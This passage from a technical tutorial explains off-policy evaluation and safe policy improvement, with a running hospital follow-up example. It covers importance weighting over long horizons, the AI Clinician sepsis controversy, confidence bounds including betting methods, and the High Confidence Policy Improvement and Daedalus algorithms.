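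Even the figure of 390 overstates the evidence about version B. Everything the hospital knows about intensive follow-up for high-risk patients comes from about 100 people, and the figure is higher only because the low-risk half of the population is well documented. An organisation should therefore also count the records behind each change the new policy would make.

### Why sequences are harder

When a policy makes several decisions about the same case, the weight of the whole sequence is the product of the weights of its steps:

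w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T.

If the hospital reconsidered follow-up every week, and each patient's risk group were drawn afresh each week, the mean squared weights would multiply too. A mean squared weight of 1.56 per week would become about 83 over ten weeks, so 10,000 ten-week histories would have an effective sample size of about 120. Over 20 weeks it would become about 6,900, and 10,000 histories would have an effective sample size of one or two.

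Real patients don't change risk group at random each week. If each patient stayed in the same group for all ten weeks, the mean squared weight would be about 513, because a high-risk patient's record would match the new policy only if the patient had received intensive follow-up every week. Only about five of the 5,000 high-risk patients would have done so.

This exponential growth is often called the curse of horizon, where the horizon is the number of decisions in a sequence. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) analyses one remedy, which is to compare policies that choose a plan for several steps at once. The paper proves that this can reduce the variance exponentially and in some cases make it independent of the horizon. Over 12 weeks, a hospital that chose follow-up monthly instead of weekly would make three decisions instead of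 12. But this helps only if the old policy also worked in monthly blocks. If doctors reconsidered every week, few patients will have received any given monthly plan for the whole month.

Per-decision weighting uses the fact that later actions can't affect earlier rewards. It multiplies each reward only by the weights up to that point:

V̂(new) = (1/n) Σ [ w₁ r₁ + γ w₁w₂ r₂ + γ² w₁w₂w₃ r₃ + … ],

where r₁ is the reward after the first decision and γ is the discount factor. If the hospital recorded an outcome every week, the first week's outcome would have a mean squared weight of 1.56 instead of 83. If the only outcome is whether the patient survives to the end, however, this weighting changes nothing.

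Marginalised weighting avoids the long product. It compares how often the two policies bring patients into each state:

w_t = [ D_new(s) / D_old(s) ] × [ P_new(a | s) / P_old(a | s) ],

where D(s) is the share of patients in state s at step t. In the example with fresh risk groups every week, follow-up does not affect the next week's group, so the first ratio is always 1. The mean squared weight of each week's outcome stays at 1.56 however long the sequence. In real data, the analyst has to estimate the first ratio, and the state must contain everything in the patient's history that matters for what happens next. A hospital that recorded this week's blood pressure but not last week's treatment might fail that condition.

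These methods often help, but neither always has lower variance than ordinary weighting when the number of decisions is finite, as Liu, Bacon and Brunskill proved in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019). Each reward's term may become less noisy, but if the terms also vary together more, their sum can become noisier. The paper also gives conditions under which the variance of ordinary weighting grows exponentially with the horizon while that of the alternatives grows only polynomially. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) instead drops from the product any state where the choice of action hardly matters.

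Model-based methods use no weights. An analyst can estimate from the records how patients move between states and then simulate the new policy. Fitted Q-evaluation, a related method, works backwards from the last decision, using a regression to predict its outcome from the patient's state and the action taken. For the decision before that, the analyst predicts the immediate reward plus the value that the first regression assigns to the new policy's next action, and so on back to the first decision. The estimates vary little from one dataset to another, but they can be badly biased. Where the records contain no examples of an action, a regression still produces a prediction, and the analyst has no zero weight to show that it is a guess.

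### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Sepsis treatment became the best-known test of these methods. Doctors disagree about how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give, and intensive care units record both in detail. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) used the records of 19,275 patients, learning a policy from 80 percent of them and evaluating it on the other 3,855. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of the two treatments. The only reward came at the end and depended on whether the patient survived.

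On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had a weight above zero, because a policy that always names one action gives a weight of zero to everyone whose doctors departed from it even once. They had also stayed for an average of only 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients, since a short stay offers fewer chances to disagree. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. (The researchers called these counts effective sample sizes. The formula above can give a lower number but never a higher one.)

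The estimates were correspondingly poor. Survival counted as +100 and death as −100, but the plain weighted estimates lay many orders of magnitude outside that range. The model-based estimates were steadier but impossibly high. With the researchers' discounting, the doctors' policy was worth about 30 and a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50, but the model-based estimates for the learned policy went up to 70. Never treating anyone scored best on a self-normalised per-decision estimate, because only patients who had received neither drug counted towards that estimate, and they were less ill to begin with. As in version C, the estimate reflected the patients who happened to match the policy instead of the whole population.

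Later that year, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) reported much better results for a similar system, the AI Clinician. Three of the team had also worked on the paper by Gottesman and colleagues. The team developed the AI Clinician on 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The self-normalised estimate of its value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

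To avoid weights of zero, they evaluated a softened policy that followed the AI Clinician's advice 99 percent of the time and took one of the other 24 actions in the remaining 1 percent. This gives every patient some weight, but if the 24 actions share the 1 percent equally, a single disagreement makes the numerator of the weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would. A history with one disagreement therefore usually has almost no weight compared with a history that has none, and the effective sample size can stay tiny.

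The AI Clinician's value of 84.5 is so high that it gives reason to doubt the estimate. The study discounted later rewards by only 1 percent per step, and the average stay in the Boston data was about 14 steps. By rough arithmetic, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17 percent, close to the 16.4 percent recorded in the test hospitals, while 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of between 1 and 2 percent. No change in fluids and vasopressors is likely to save nine in ten of the patients who now die of sepsis.

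In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues pointed out that in most repetitions the same method rated a policy of giving no drugs above the doctors' policy. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy reflected only the healthiest patients. They denied that the same was true of the AI Clinician's estimate, because the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used their own model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They emphasised that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and far from ready for use on patients.

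The objection about reproduction is fair, but the answer about healthy patients is incomplete. The estimate for a policy that recommends more vasopressors can still depend on a few unrepresentative patients who received them and recovered. The developers also defended their system by showing that in 513 of its 750 patient states, more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended treatment. That shows some overlap, but one agreement at a logging probability of 5 percent gives a weight of about 20, and two in a row give about 400. The paper's check on the logging probabilities is also less reassuring than its main result. When the developers estimated the doctors' policy in 500 different ways, the AI Clinician's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4 percent of cases.

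As further evidence, the developers reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the doses that the AI Clinician recommended. Gottesman and colleagues had already found the same pattern for policies that chose treatments at random or gave none. Very ill patients receive large doses and die more often, so for almost any policy that recommends modest doses, mortality will be high among patients whose doses were far from the recommendation.

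### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Newer clinical studies still rely on the same estimates. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) uses self-normalised weighting, and *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) adds per-decision and doubly robust versions. More studies now report effective sample sizes, which are often as small as they were in 2018.

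*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) gives an extreme case. On 500 held-out patients, one learned policy had an effective sample size of 1.0 because a single patient carried 499.9 of the total weight of 500, even though the researchers had capped each step's weight at 20. They therefore rely on fitted Q-evaluation, and say that the values they report are not estimates of treatment effects or changes in mortality.

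*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows that switching to fitted Q-evaluation doesn't solve the problem. The study covers 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea and two decisions about drugs that prevent blood clots. Even with only two decisions, the effective sample size fell to 0.21 percent of the records, or about 94 patients, partly because doctors rarely chose some of the six treatments. Fitted Q-evaluation then suggested that a learned policy was better than the doctors' by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). This gain was small, since the smallest difference that matters to patients is 0.167 on the same scale, but it looked statistically reliable.

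Rhee then subtracted from each outcome the part that the patient's condition on admission predicted. The apparent gain fell to 0.0025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This subtraction would not change the estimated gain if the policy were fixed and the evaluation perfect, because treatment can't change a patient's condition on admission and both policies face the same patients. The drop therefore suggests that the original evaluation had not fully adjusted for how ill patients were. This evidence is not conclusive, because Rhee also learned a new policy for each version of the outcome, and the subtraction may have removed up to 27 percent of any real benefit. Rhee also found that the learning algorithms predicted gains for their own policies that were 5 to 131 times larger than the gains estimated by fitted Q-evaluation, so an organisation should never rely on those predictions.

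Other clinical studies report widely varying effective sample sizes. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* covers a sedative, *Smart Imitator* compares seven learned policies for sepsis, and *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* covers low blood pressure.

| Study | Records | Effective sample size | Share of records |
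|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues, sepsis | 3,855 | 25 | 0.6% |
| *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies*, sepsis | 500 | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| Rhee, stroke | 44,894 | about 94 | 0.2% |
| Dexmedetomidine study, original hospital data | 2,531 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Dexmedetomidine study, outside data | 274 | 8 | 2.9% |
| *Smart Imitator*, sepsis | 37,915 | 80 to 1,266 | 0.2% to 3.3% |
| Hypotension study | 1,000 | 705 to 785 | 71% to 79% |

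The dexmedetomidine researchers concede that their numbers are too small to evaluate the policy with reasonable certainty. *Smart Imitator* less cautiously describes effective sample sizes of 733 and 860 as "strong alignment with clinician actions", although they are about 2 percent of the records.

The hypotension study did much better because its policies make recommendations only where doctors had chosen several different treatments for similar patients. Version B of the hospital could similarly propose giving intensive follow-up to 10 percent of high-risk patients, up from 2 percent, instead of to all of them. Its 10,000 records would then count as about 8,200 instead of 390. But this policy would prevent only about 3 readmissions per 1,000 patients, compared with 39 for the full change.

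## From an estimate to a lower bound

From 1,000 records in version A of the hospital example, the analyst estimated that the new policy would raise the success rate by 0.02. Chance alone often produces an estimate that large. Each record contributes its weighted outcome minus its recorded outcome, or (w − 1) r, to the estimated gain. Over 1,000 records, the average of these contributions has a standard error of about 0.021. A new policy exactly as good as the baseline would show an estimated gain of at least 0.02 about 17 percent of the time. A policy one percentage point worse, at the edge of the tolerance, would do so about 8 percent of the time. In version B, where some records have a weight of 50, this worse policy would do so about 40 percent of the time.

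An estimate is therefore "not very useful without considering variance information", as *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) puts it. A lower bound accounts for the variance. It is a number L, calculated from the records, that exceeds the true difference V(new) − V(baseline) with probability at most δ. The hospital approves the new policy if L ≥ −ζ and otherwise keeps the baseline.

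This rule meets the formal requirement. If the new policy breaks the tolerance, the true difference is below −ζ, so the hospital can approve the policy only if L is above the true difference. That happens with probability at most δ. The hospital must choose the policy before it looks at these records, because testing several candidates on them would give each one a chance to pass by luck.

If the average follows a bell curve, L is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors. For version A, that is 0.02 − 1.645 × 0.021, or about −0.015. This is below −0.01, so the hospital keeps its baseline even though the new policy is estimated to do better.

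*READY or Not* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to AI agents in companies. It freezes the policy that decides which cases go to human review, then uses separate cases to calculate a one-sided lower bound on the policy's reliability, and approves the policy only if that bound is high enough.

### Bounds that assume little

Hoeffding's inequality needs only independent records and a known range. If every contribution lies within an interval of length b, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

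true mean ≥ sample mean − b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

In version A, the contributions run from −1 to 1, so b is 2 and the hospital subtracts 0.077 from an estimate based on 1,000 records. In version B, they run from −1 to 49, so b is 50 and the hospital subtracts 1.94, which is more than the largest possible change in a success rate. The formula uses only the range of the contributions, so a weight of 50 increases the subtraction by the same amount whether one patient in a million has it or one in a hundred.

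The problem is far worse for sequences of decisions, where the weights multiply. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested several bounds on 100,000 attempts at a simplified Mountain Car task with 20 decisions each. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, even though the quantity being estimated cannot be negative.

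An empirical-Bernstein bound reduces the effect of the range by also using the sample variance. The range then matters in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. But this still gave −129,703 on the Mountain Car data, so Thomas and colleagues also truncated the weighted returns. They replaced each return X with Y = min(X, c), where c is a fixed cap. Cutting off large values can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the mean of X. With the same cap for every record, their bound is

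L = Ȳ − √( 2 s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7 c ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) ),

where Ȳ and s² are the sample mean and variance of the truncated returns. A high cap makes the last term large, while a low cap removes too much of the mean. The analyst must choose c without using the records that go into the bound, so Thomas and colleagues used a twentieth of the records to choose it and the rest to calculate L. On Mountain Car the best cap was about 100 and the bound was 0.154. Anderson's inequality, which depends on the largest return observed instead of the largest possible one, gave 0.055.

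The truncated bound assumes that the records are independent, that the logging probabilities are correct and that the weighted outcomes are never negative. The hospital's contributions can be as low as −1, so it would add 1 to each before calculating the bound and subtract 1 afterwards. If the new policy takes actions that the baseline never took, the bound remains valid, because the plain estimate is then too low. In version C, the hospital would fail to approve the policy. Methods that rely on the average weight being 1 don't guarantee a valid bound in this case.

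Even this bound can require millions of records. Thomas and colleagues also tested it on a simulator built from a large company's website data, where a new advertising policy raised the average number of clicks per visitor from about 0.0765 to 0.086. They needed 2 million visitor histories to show with 95 percent confidence that the new policy was better, and the lower bound was then only 0.077. With 5 million, it rose to 0.0803. The company's site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, far more than the number of patients any hospital discharges daily.

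### Student's t and the bootstrap

Strict bounds are usually too pessimistic in practice, according to *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), so analysts often use approximate ones. Student's t gives

L = sample mean − t s / √n,

where s is the sample standard deviation and t is about 1.65 for a large sample at δ = 0.05. It assumes that the average of the n contributions follows a bell curve. This becomes true as records accumulate, provided the variance is finite, but it can take a very long time if most of the information comes from a few large weights.

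The bootstrap estimates the shape of the distribution from the records. The analyst draws n records at random from the existing n, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. After doing this about 2,000 times, the analyst uses a low percentile of the averages as the bound. The BCa version adjusts that percentile for bias and skew. The bootstrap assumes that the records resemble the population, including its rare cases. If none of the records has a very large weight, resampling cannot produce one that does.

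In their paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues compared the three methods on draws from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a long upper tail and a mean of 100. For sample sizes from 20 to 2,000, they calculated a 95 percent lower bound in each of 100,000 trials and counted how often it exceeded the true mean. The truncated bound never did. The Student's t bound did so in less than the allowed 5 percent of trials for small samples and approached 5 percent for larger ones. The BCa bootstrap bound exceeded the mean in around 5 percent of trials at every sample size.

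A bound that is allowed to err in 5,000 of 100,000 trials but never does is looser than necessary, which wastes data. But the simulation doesn't show that the bootstrap is reliable for importance weights, because the simulated data are much less extreme. The largest of 2,000 draws from this gamma distribution is typically about five times the mean, while the largest weighted return in the Mountain Car data was more than 1,600 times the mean. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, is 1.4 for the gamma distribution and about 11 for the hospital's contributions in version B.

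How cautious a lower bound is also depends on the direction of the tail. When the rare large values are positive, as in the simulation, a sample without them has an average that is too low, so the bound is usually cautious. The doubly robust estimate can have a long negative tail, because it makes a large negative correction when a heavily weighted patient does worse than the model predicted.

Suppose the hospital in version B uses this estimate with an accurate outcome model. Only about 10 of its 1,000 records are for high-risk patients on intensive follow-up, and 22 percent of such patients are readmitted. In about 11 percent of possible sets of records, none of these patients is readmitted. Every correction for them is then positive, the sample variance is too small, and the t bound is usually above the true difference. The bound's error rate is therefore more than 10 percent, over twice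 what the hospital allowed.

Approximate bounds need far less data than strict bounds. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports a reduction of up to an order of magnitude. With the bootstrap, the policy-improvement algorithm of Thomas and colleagues could certify better policies from as few as 50 recorded attempts. The approximation is reasonable in version A, where no weight exceeds 2. In version B, the hospital should not rely on the approximation until the hospital has hundreds of records of high-risk patients on intensive follow-up.

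### Tighter bounds from betting

Since 2020, researchers have developed strict bounds that need less data. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) derives them from an imaginary game. A sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against a claim about the true mean, one record at a time. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the sceptic's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. An analyst can therefore reject a claim once the sceptic's wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

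To approve the new policy in version A, the hospital has to reject the claim that it is one percentage point worse than the baseline. After each record, the sceptic's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ [ (w − 1) r + 0.01 ],

where λ is the stake. With λ = 0.067, each high-risk patient who succeeds with intensive follow-up raises the wealth by 6.8 percent, and each one who succeeds with standard follow-up lowers it by 6.6 percent. A readmission barely changes it. If the new policy really is one point worse, the wealth stays the same on average. If it is better, the wealth tends to grow and eventually reaches 20. The lower bound L is the smallest difference that the sceptic has not yet managed to reject.

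The bound is valid for any stake that depends only on earlier records and can't make the wealth negative, but good stakes make it tighter. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of this betting framework. A better strategy adapts to the variance and asymmetry of the data.

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) applied the betting method to off-policy evaluation. It added a second bet on whether the average weight differs from 1, which helps distinguish a good policy from one that looks good because of chance variation in the weights. In 1,000 simulated datasets, the bounds' error rate with both bets approached the allowed 5 percent from below, while the bounds from a single bet remained more cautious than necessary.

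Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, extended the method to doubly robust estimates and to baselines that change as they learn. Their bounds don't require knowing the maximum weight. In their example, most people in a trial have a one-in-five chance of getting a new treatment, but a small high-risk group has a one-in-1,000 chance. Most of the weights for treated patients are then 5, but a bound that depends on the maximum has to allow for 1,000. In their simulations, betting intervals for a fixed number of records were clearly narrower than those of Thomas and colleagues, although Waudby-Smith and colleagues caution that the comparison was not comprehensive.

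Betting also lets an organisation check its results repeatedly. An ordinary bound is valid only for a number of records chosen in advance. If a hospital recalculated it every month and switched policies the first time the new one passed, the failure probability would be above δ, because each check gives a bad policy another chance to pass. The betting guarantee covers the sceptic's wealth throughout the game, so the hospital can keep adding records and stop whenever the policy passes. But the tightest version assumes that the policy's value stays constant. When Waudby-Smith and colleagues simulated a sudden change after 1,000 records, that version's bounds no longer contained the true average, and they needed a different construction to track it.

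Other work deals specifically with heavy tails:

- *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (2022) gives a simulation in which the arrival of one very large weight visibly lowered an empirical-Bernstein bound, while the paper's own bound did not move.
- Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, built a lower bound on the self-normalised estimate and found it tighter than its main competitors.
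- *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) uses Cantelli's inequality, which needs only a finite variance. The price is that the analyst must subtract about 4.4 standard errors at δ = 0.05, compared with 1.645 under a bell curve.
- *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) covers cases where even the variance may be infinite. Its guarantees then improve more slowly than 1/√n. At a rate of 1/n^⅓, for example, halving the error takes eight times as many records instead of four.

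Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, have since applied betting to learning a policy as well as evaluating one. All of these bounds limit only the error from having a finite number of records, so they cannot correct wrong logging probabilities or a missing cause of both the treatment and the outcome.

### Bounding the difference on the same records

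The hospital could calculate a lower bound for the new policy and an upper bound for the baseline, then compare them. To keep the total failure probability at 0.05, it would have to limit each bound's failure probability to 0.025. It would also be allowing for a very unlikely case, in which the same patients make the new policy look too good and the baseline look too bad.

Bounding the difference directly avoids both problems. With a success rate of 0.8, the variance of one weighted outcome in version A is about 0.60, the variance of one recorded outcome is 0.16 and their covariance is also 0.16. The variance of the difference is therefore

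0.60 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.44.

The variance of the difference is smaller than the variance for the new policy alone, even though the difference also includes the baseline. If the true gain is 0.02 and the estimate matches it, establishing that the policy is within the tolerance takes about 5,900 records with separate bell-curve bounds on the two values, but only about 1,300 with a bound on the difference.

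*Δ-OPE* (2024) gives a condition under which the difference between the two policies' values has a tighter interval than the new policy's value. The paper also covers companies that collect records under a more random version of their usual policy. Estimating the value of either the new or the usual policy then requires importance weights, and the records must have overlap with both. For sequences of decisions, *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates how the two policies differ in the states they reach, instead of estimating each policy separately.

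Sawarni and colleagues also bound the improvement over the baseline directly. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, their method wrongly approved a policy at most 5 percent of the time. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) notes that its bell-curve interval requires the variance of the difference between the two policies to stay above zero, which fails if the policies are identical. If they are almost identical, the difference depends on the few records where they disagree, so the analyst should check how many there are.

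In their policy-improvement experiments, Thomas and colleagues used an estimated floor and ignored its sampling error. Suppose the hospital estimates its baseline from 1,000 old records, then tests the new policy on 10,000 others with a bell-curve bound at δ = 0.05. A new policy at the edge of the tolerance will pass about 19 percent of the time, because the estimated floor is often too low. If the hospital instead estimates the floor from the same 10,000 records, the errors partly cancel and the policy passes about 3 percent of the time. That is within the 5 percent limit, but good policies are harder to approve this way than with a direct bound on the difference.

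The omission did no visible harm in the experiments. Wrong approvals stayed below 0.6 percent on Mountain Car and never occurred in the other two test problems. But a low error rate is easy to achieve when most candidates are better than the initial policy. *READY or Not* handles a similar problem more carefully. If its calculation uses an estimate from separate human-review data, the analyst must account for the uncertainty in that estimate, for example by replacing the estimate with its own lower bound.

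Karampatziakis and colleagues applied a betting bound on the difference to what they call gated deployment, in which a new policy waits while the current one keeps collecting records. They tested this on handwritten digit recognition, where the new policy was about 17 percentage points more accurate. At δ = 0.01, they could conclude from the bound that the new policy was better after 657 records, without using it on a single case. A live comparison needed 440 records, half of them under the new policy. The extra records are worth collecting to avoid exposing anyone to an untested policy, but few hospitals will find an improvement as large as 17 points, and smaller ones take more records to detect.

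### How many records the hospital needs

Suppose that the true gain is 0.02 in both versions A and B. To keep the arithmetic simple, use a success rate of 0.8 throughout when calculating the variance. The average weight is 1, so the variance of one contribution is

σ² = 0.8 × (mean squared weight − 1) − 0.02².

This is about 0.44 in version A and 19.6 in version B. A bell-curve test passes if the estimate minus 1.645 σ/√n is at least −ζ. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the true gain must be a further 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, so

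n = (1.645 + 0.84)² σ² / (0.02 + ζ)².

With ζ = 0.01, the hospital needs about 3,100 records in version A and about 135,000 in version B. If it discharges 1,000 patients a year, that is about three years of records in version A and 135 years in version B. If it accepted no loss, it would need about 6,900 records in version A.

The easiest way to compare the stricter bounds is by how many records a new policy needs to pass under each one when its estimated gain equals its true gain. The estimate falls below the true gain about half the time, so a policy tested on that many records has only about an even chance of approval.

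| Bound on the difference | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 6,700 | 4.2 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | 4,700 | 190,000 |
| Betting, with the best stake known in advance | 3,000 | 130,000 |
| Bell curve | 1,300 | 59,000 |

Truncation would not help here, because the largest weights are common enough that a lower cap would remove too much of the mean. A real betting strategy would need somewhat more records than the table gives, because it has to learn a good stake as it goes. Even so, a hospital in version A can get a strict guarantee with little more than twice the data needed for an approximate one. In version B, betting needs about 4 million fewer records than Hoeffding's inequality, but still far more than the hospital is likely to have.

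In version A, a good outcome model reduces the number of records needed by more than switching from the betting bound to the bell curve does. The doubly robust estimate removes the noise from how chance divided the patients between the two kinds of follow-up. With an accurate model and the success rates used earlier, the bell-curve test needs about 700 records instead of 3,100 for an 80 percent chance of passing, close to the 650 calculated earlier by comparing success rates within the high-risk group. Karampatziakis and colleagues also found that adding a model of the outcomes greatly improved their lower bound.

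In version B, the same change reduces the number of records required from 135,000 to about 32,000. Only about 320 of those would be for high-risk patients who received intensive follow-up. The hospital could collect 320 such records much sooner if it gave intensive follow-up to more of its high-risk patients, chosen at random.

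## Searching for a policy without spoiling the test

A lower bound calculated at δ = 0.05 is reliable for one policy that the hospital chose before looking at the test records. Suppose the hospital instead tests two candidates on the same records, both of which break the tolerance, and adopts either one if it passes. Write A for the event that the first candidate passes and B for the event that the second does. Then

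P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ 2δ.

This is the union bound, and it holds however the two tests are related. If the tests are independent, the hospital adopts a bad policy 9.75 percent of the time. If the candidates are almost identical, they nearly always pass or fail together, so the rate stays close to 5 percent.

A learning algorithm compares far more than two policies. Each bound is wrong only 5 percent of the time, but a search for policies that pass will find the cases where it is wrong. If 20 candidates lie just below the tolerance and their tests are independent, at least one passes 64 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such candidates, about 50 pass.

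Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, simulated a treatment that did slight harm on average, so the best policy was to treat nobody. An analyst who adopted the policy with the highest estimated gain, without a safety test, replaced the best policy with a worse one more than 80 percent of the time.

### A fifth of the records for the search

High Confidence Policy Improvement, the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, uses different records for the search and the test. It has four steps:

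1. Put one fifth of the records in a search set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the search set to find a single candidate policy.
3. Calculate the candidate's lower bound from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the floor, and otherwise return "no solution found".

The hospital doesn't use the test records to choose the candidate, so the bound is as reliable as if the policy had been fixed in advance. The failure probability is still at most δ, even if the search compared a million policies. But this limit holds only if the hospital uses the test set once. If the candidate fails the test and the hospital tries another on the same records, the limit rises to 2δ.

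To keep the two sets separate, *StepCOPS* (2026), a method for selecting among language-model policies, requires the analyst to fix the candidates, outcome models, weight caps, tuning settings and tie-breaking rules before seeing the test records. It also keeps each sequence of decisions whole when dividing the records. A hospital should likewise put all of a patient's records in the same set.

### Predicting whether a candidate will pass

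Any learning algorithm could do the searching, but Thomas and colleagues designed theirs with the test in mind. For every policy it considers, it predicts the lower bound that the test will produce. With a bell-curve bound, the prediction is

predicted bound = x̄ − 1.645 s / √m,

where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation in the search set and m is the number of test records. Among the policies with a predicted bound above the floor, the algorithm picks the one with the highest predicted value. If there are none, it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound.

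Suppose the hospital in version B has 5,000 records, 1,000 for the search and 4,000 for the test, and applies this rule to the difference from its baseline. If the estimates from the search set are accurate, applying the new policy to every patient would prevent 39 readmissions per 1,000, but its predicted bound is −0.075, far below the −0.01 that the tolerance allows. The hospital could instead apply the new policy to a random 10 percent of patients and the baseline to everyone else. This would prevent only 4 readmissions per 1,000, but the algorithm would choose it because its predicted bound, −0.0075, is within the tolerance.

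The estimates may not be accurate, because only about 10 of the 1,000 search records are for high-risk patients on intensive follow-up. If all 10 patients happened to succeed, the full change would look much better than it is. To limit this kind of overfitting, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one:

P_mix(a | x) = α P_new(a | x) + (1 − α) P_old(a | x).

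With α = 0.5, for example, an action that had a probability of 0.4 under the initial policy must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 under the new one. A small α prevents the search from selecting a policy far from the initial one that only looks good by chance, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the search set into up to 20 parts, searches for a policy using all but one part, and scores the result on the part it left out. After doing this for each part and each value of α, it picks the α with the best average score and uses it to search for a policy on the whole search set.

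Mixing adds no evidence about the new policy. If w is a record's weight under the new policy, its weight under the mixture is 1 + α(w − 1), so the estimated gain and its standard error both shrink in proportion to α. The predicted bound for the 10 percent mixture is therefore exactly a tenth of the bound for the full change. Both policies would fail at a tolerance of zero. The mixture passes at a tolerance of 0.01 because it changes so few patients' care that even a harmful treatment would do little damage.

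To stop small losses from adding up over many such steps, the hospital should always compare new policies with the original baseline.

### The experiments of 2015

Choosing α by cross-validation reduced the number of attempts needed on Mountain Car from 900 to 400 under the strict bound. With 5,000 attempts, the algorithm found an optimal policy whether it used the strict bound, Student's t or the bootstrap. Thomas and colleagues also tested a repeated version of the algorithm on Mountain Car, on a small grid that the policy had to cross in at most 10 moves, and on a marketing problem.

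For marketing, they again used a company's website data to build a simulator, so they did not try the new policies on real visitors. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), a later review that includes the study, 31 numbers described each simulated visitor, and the policy chose between two groups of advertisements up to 20 times. When it chose at random, about 0.38 percent of choices led to a click, so most visitor histories contained no clicks.

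The rate of wrong approvals was under 0.6 percent on Mountain Car and zero elsewhere. The marketing result is weak evidence, however, because it comes from only 10 runs. If each run had a 5 percent chance of a wrong approval, there would still be none in 10 runs about 60 percent of the time.

### Daedalus and the error over many rounds

Thomas and colleagues call the repeated version Daedalus. It keeps a list of approved policies, which at first contains only the initial policy. In each round, Daedalus does the following:

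1. It uses the approved policy with the highest predicted value to collect a batch of new records.
2. It adds a fifth of the batch to the search set and the rest to the test set.
3. It searches for a candidate and tests it.
4. If the candidate passes and has a higher predicted value than every policy on the list, it adds the candidate to the list and empties the test set.

The chance of approving a policy below the floor is at most δ in each round. To find the chance over k rounds, let Aᵢ be the event that round i approves such a policy. By the union bound,

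P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_k) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_k) ≤ kδ.

A probability can't exceed 1, so the limit is min{1, kδ}. The published paper mistakenly gives min{1, 2δ} for any number of rounds. If each of three rounds has an independent 5 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 14.3 percent, which is more than 2δ, or 10 percent. Thomas (2017) corrected the formula to min{1, kδ} in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, and the 2020 review gives the correct version.

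If a hospital ran monthly rounds at δ = 0.05, the limit on the risk after a year would be 60 percent, not 10 percent. After 20 rounds the limit would reach 100 percent, so there would be no guarantee. The true risk may be lower. If the rounds were independent, it would be 1 − (1 − δ)^k, or 46 percent after a year, but Thomas notes that nobody has shown that this formula applies to Daedalus, because the rounds share search records.

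The hospital can keep the risk for the whole year at 5 percent by testing at δ/12 each month. With a bell-curve bound, it would then need about twice as many test records per round to keep the same chance of approving a good policy.

Emptying the test set after each approval wastes data, so Thomas and colleagues also proposed Daedalus2, which keeps the old test records but weakens the guarantee. The first test set helps determine which policy the organisation uses next. That policy affects which records the organisation collects, and those records influence the next candidate. When Daedalus2 reuses the first test set to test this candidate, the candidate is no longer independent of that test set, so the weighted outcomes may be biased in its favour.

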